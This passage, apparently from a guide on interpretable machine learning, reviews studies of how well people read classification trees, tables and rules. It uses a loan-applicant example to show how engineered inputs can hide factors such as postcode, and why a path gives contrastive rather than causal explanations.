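Working out what would change a decision is harder than following a path. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues tested 69 people on trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sort animals into groups such as mammals and birds (*What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, 2016). All 69 did the classification task, and 52 completed the rest of the survey.

| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
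|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Check whether a statement agrees with the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Say which facts must change, stay the same or don't matter for a different result | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Find an unusual property, such as a bird that can't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

If the lender sent Ana its tree, she would face the task about changing the result. That task took longer partly because people had to click more times, but they also made more mistakes. Data-mining experts got 96% right and students 83%. The participants were all researchers, staff or students in computing, so ordinary loan applicants might do worse. A lender should work out the useful changes itself instead of leaving applicants to find them in a diagram.

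Having to look further down the tree slowed readers most. Looking one level deeper significantly increased the time to classify an animal in 13 of 18 comparisons. The number of leaves had less effect on questions about a single case, but it correlated closely (0.97) with how difficult people found the tree as a whole. This supports judging a tree by the length of its paths if applicants will read only their own path, and by its number of leaves if a reviewer has to understand the whole policy. A lender could also prioritize short paths for refusals, since people it approves rarely need an explanation.

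Piltaver and colleagues found that negative statements slowed people down and led to more mistakes. "At least six months in the job" is therefore better than "not less than six months in the job".

A table may be easier to read than a tree. Huysmans and colleagues' *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011) compared the three formats with business students who had never used any of them. The students classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers measured their speed, accuracy and confidence. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the results favoured decision tables in which each case matches exactly one entry.

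In another study that Piltaver and colleagues describe, 50 students found trees easier to understand than rules. Graduate students in a study by Bastani and colleagues also did better with a tree than with a list of rules. So the evidence favours trees over rule lists, but a lender with a small tree could easily print it as a table too and ask a few customers which version they prefer.

### Whether readable models help people catch mistakes

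Understanding a model doesn't necessarily help people notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran randomised experiments with 3,800 people. The models made the same predictions but used different numbers of inputs, and only some participants could see how their model worked. Participants who could see how a model with few inputs worked were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them.

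People who could see inside the model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that these participants had too much information to process. The models were linear formulas for apartment prices, so the effect could differ with trees. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that a doctor will catch a bad prediction just because she can see the path. It could ask her to record her own estimate before she sees the prediction, which would at least make large disagreements obvious.

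Bell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), which tested how well people understood models in two areas of public policy. The tasks included predicting a model's output and identifying its most important input. Participants could understand opaque models with explanations as well as they understood simple ones, and extra information sometimes made their answers worse. This doesn't weaken the case for a tree whose path has to give the real reasons for a refusal, because people can understand an explanation that is wrong. Still, a lender has to test whether its customers understand the path, even when the tree is small.

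### Engineered inputs

A path is only as clear as the inputs it tests. Suppose a lender replaces the debt ratio with an "affordability ratio", which adds estimated living costs to debt payments and divides the total by income. The tree refuses anyone above 70%. Two applicants each earn $4,000 a month and pay $1,400 towards their debts, but the lender estimates living costs from postcodes, so their ratios can differ if they live in different areas.

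| Postcode | Estimated living costs | Affordability ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | $1,500 | 72.5% | Refuse |
| South | $1,200 | 65.0% | Approve |

The postcode of the applicant in the north made the difference, but it doesn't appear anywhere in the tree. Her path contains one short test, "affordability ratio above 70%", which most people would think they understood. Piltaver and colleagues found that people read trees more easily when the labels are meaningful, but a clear name can also hide a complicated calculation.

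A lender or reviewer should therefore trace each engineered input back to the facts on the form, change those facts one at a time, and recalculate the input before running the tree. If an input, such as a fraud score, comes from a network, the path depends on a model nobody can read, much like a path through the gates of a soft tree. The lender would need a separate explanation of that score.

### Rules and causes

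The tests on a path reflect statistical patterns in past cases and don't show what caused the outcomes. Suppose Ana's sister lends her money without a written agreement, and Ana pays off enough debt with it that her recorded payments fall to 39% of her income. The tree now gives her a default risk of 4%, and the lender approves her loan. But she still owes her sister the money, and most of the people behind the 4% figure reached that leaf without such help, so her real risk may have barely changed.

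The same applies in medicine. The tree for COVID-19 patients predicted death when LDH, the marker of tissue damage, was high. A drug that lowered LDH without protecting the tissue could change the prediction to "survives" without saving the patient.

State and colleagues call the closest case with a different result "contrastive" instead of "counterfactual" to avoid confusion with causal claims. A lender should be equally careful in its letters. It can tell Ana that she would have got the loan if her debt payments had been 40% of her income or less. But it would need evidence about what happens when people like her reduce their debts before telling her that reducing her payments would make her less likely to default.
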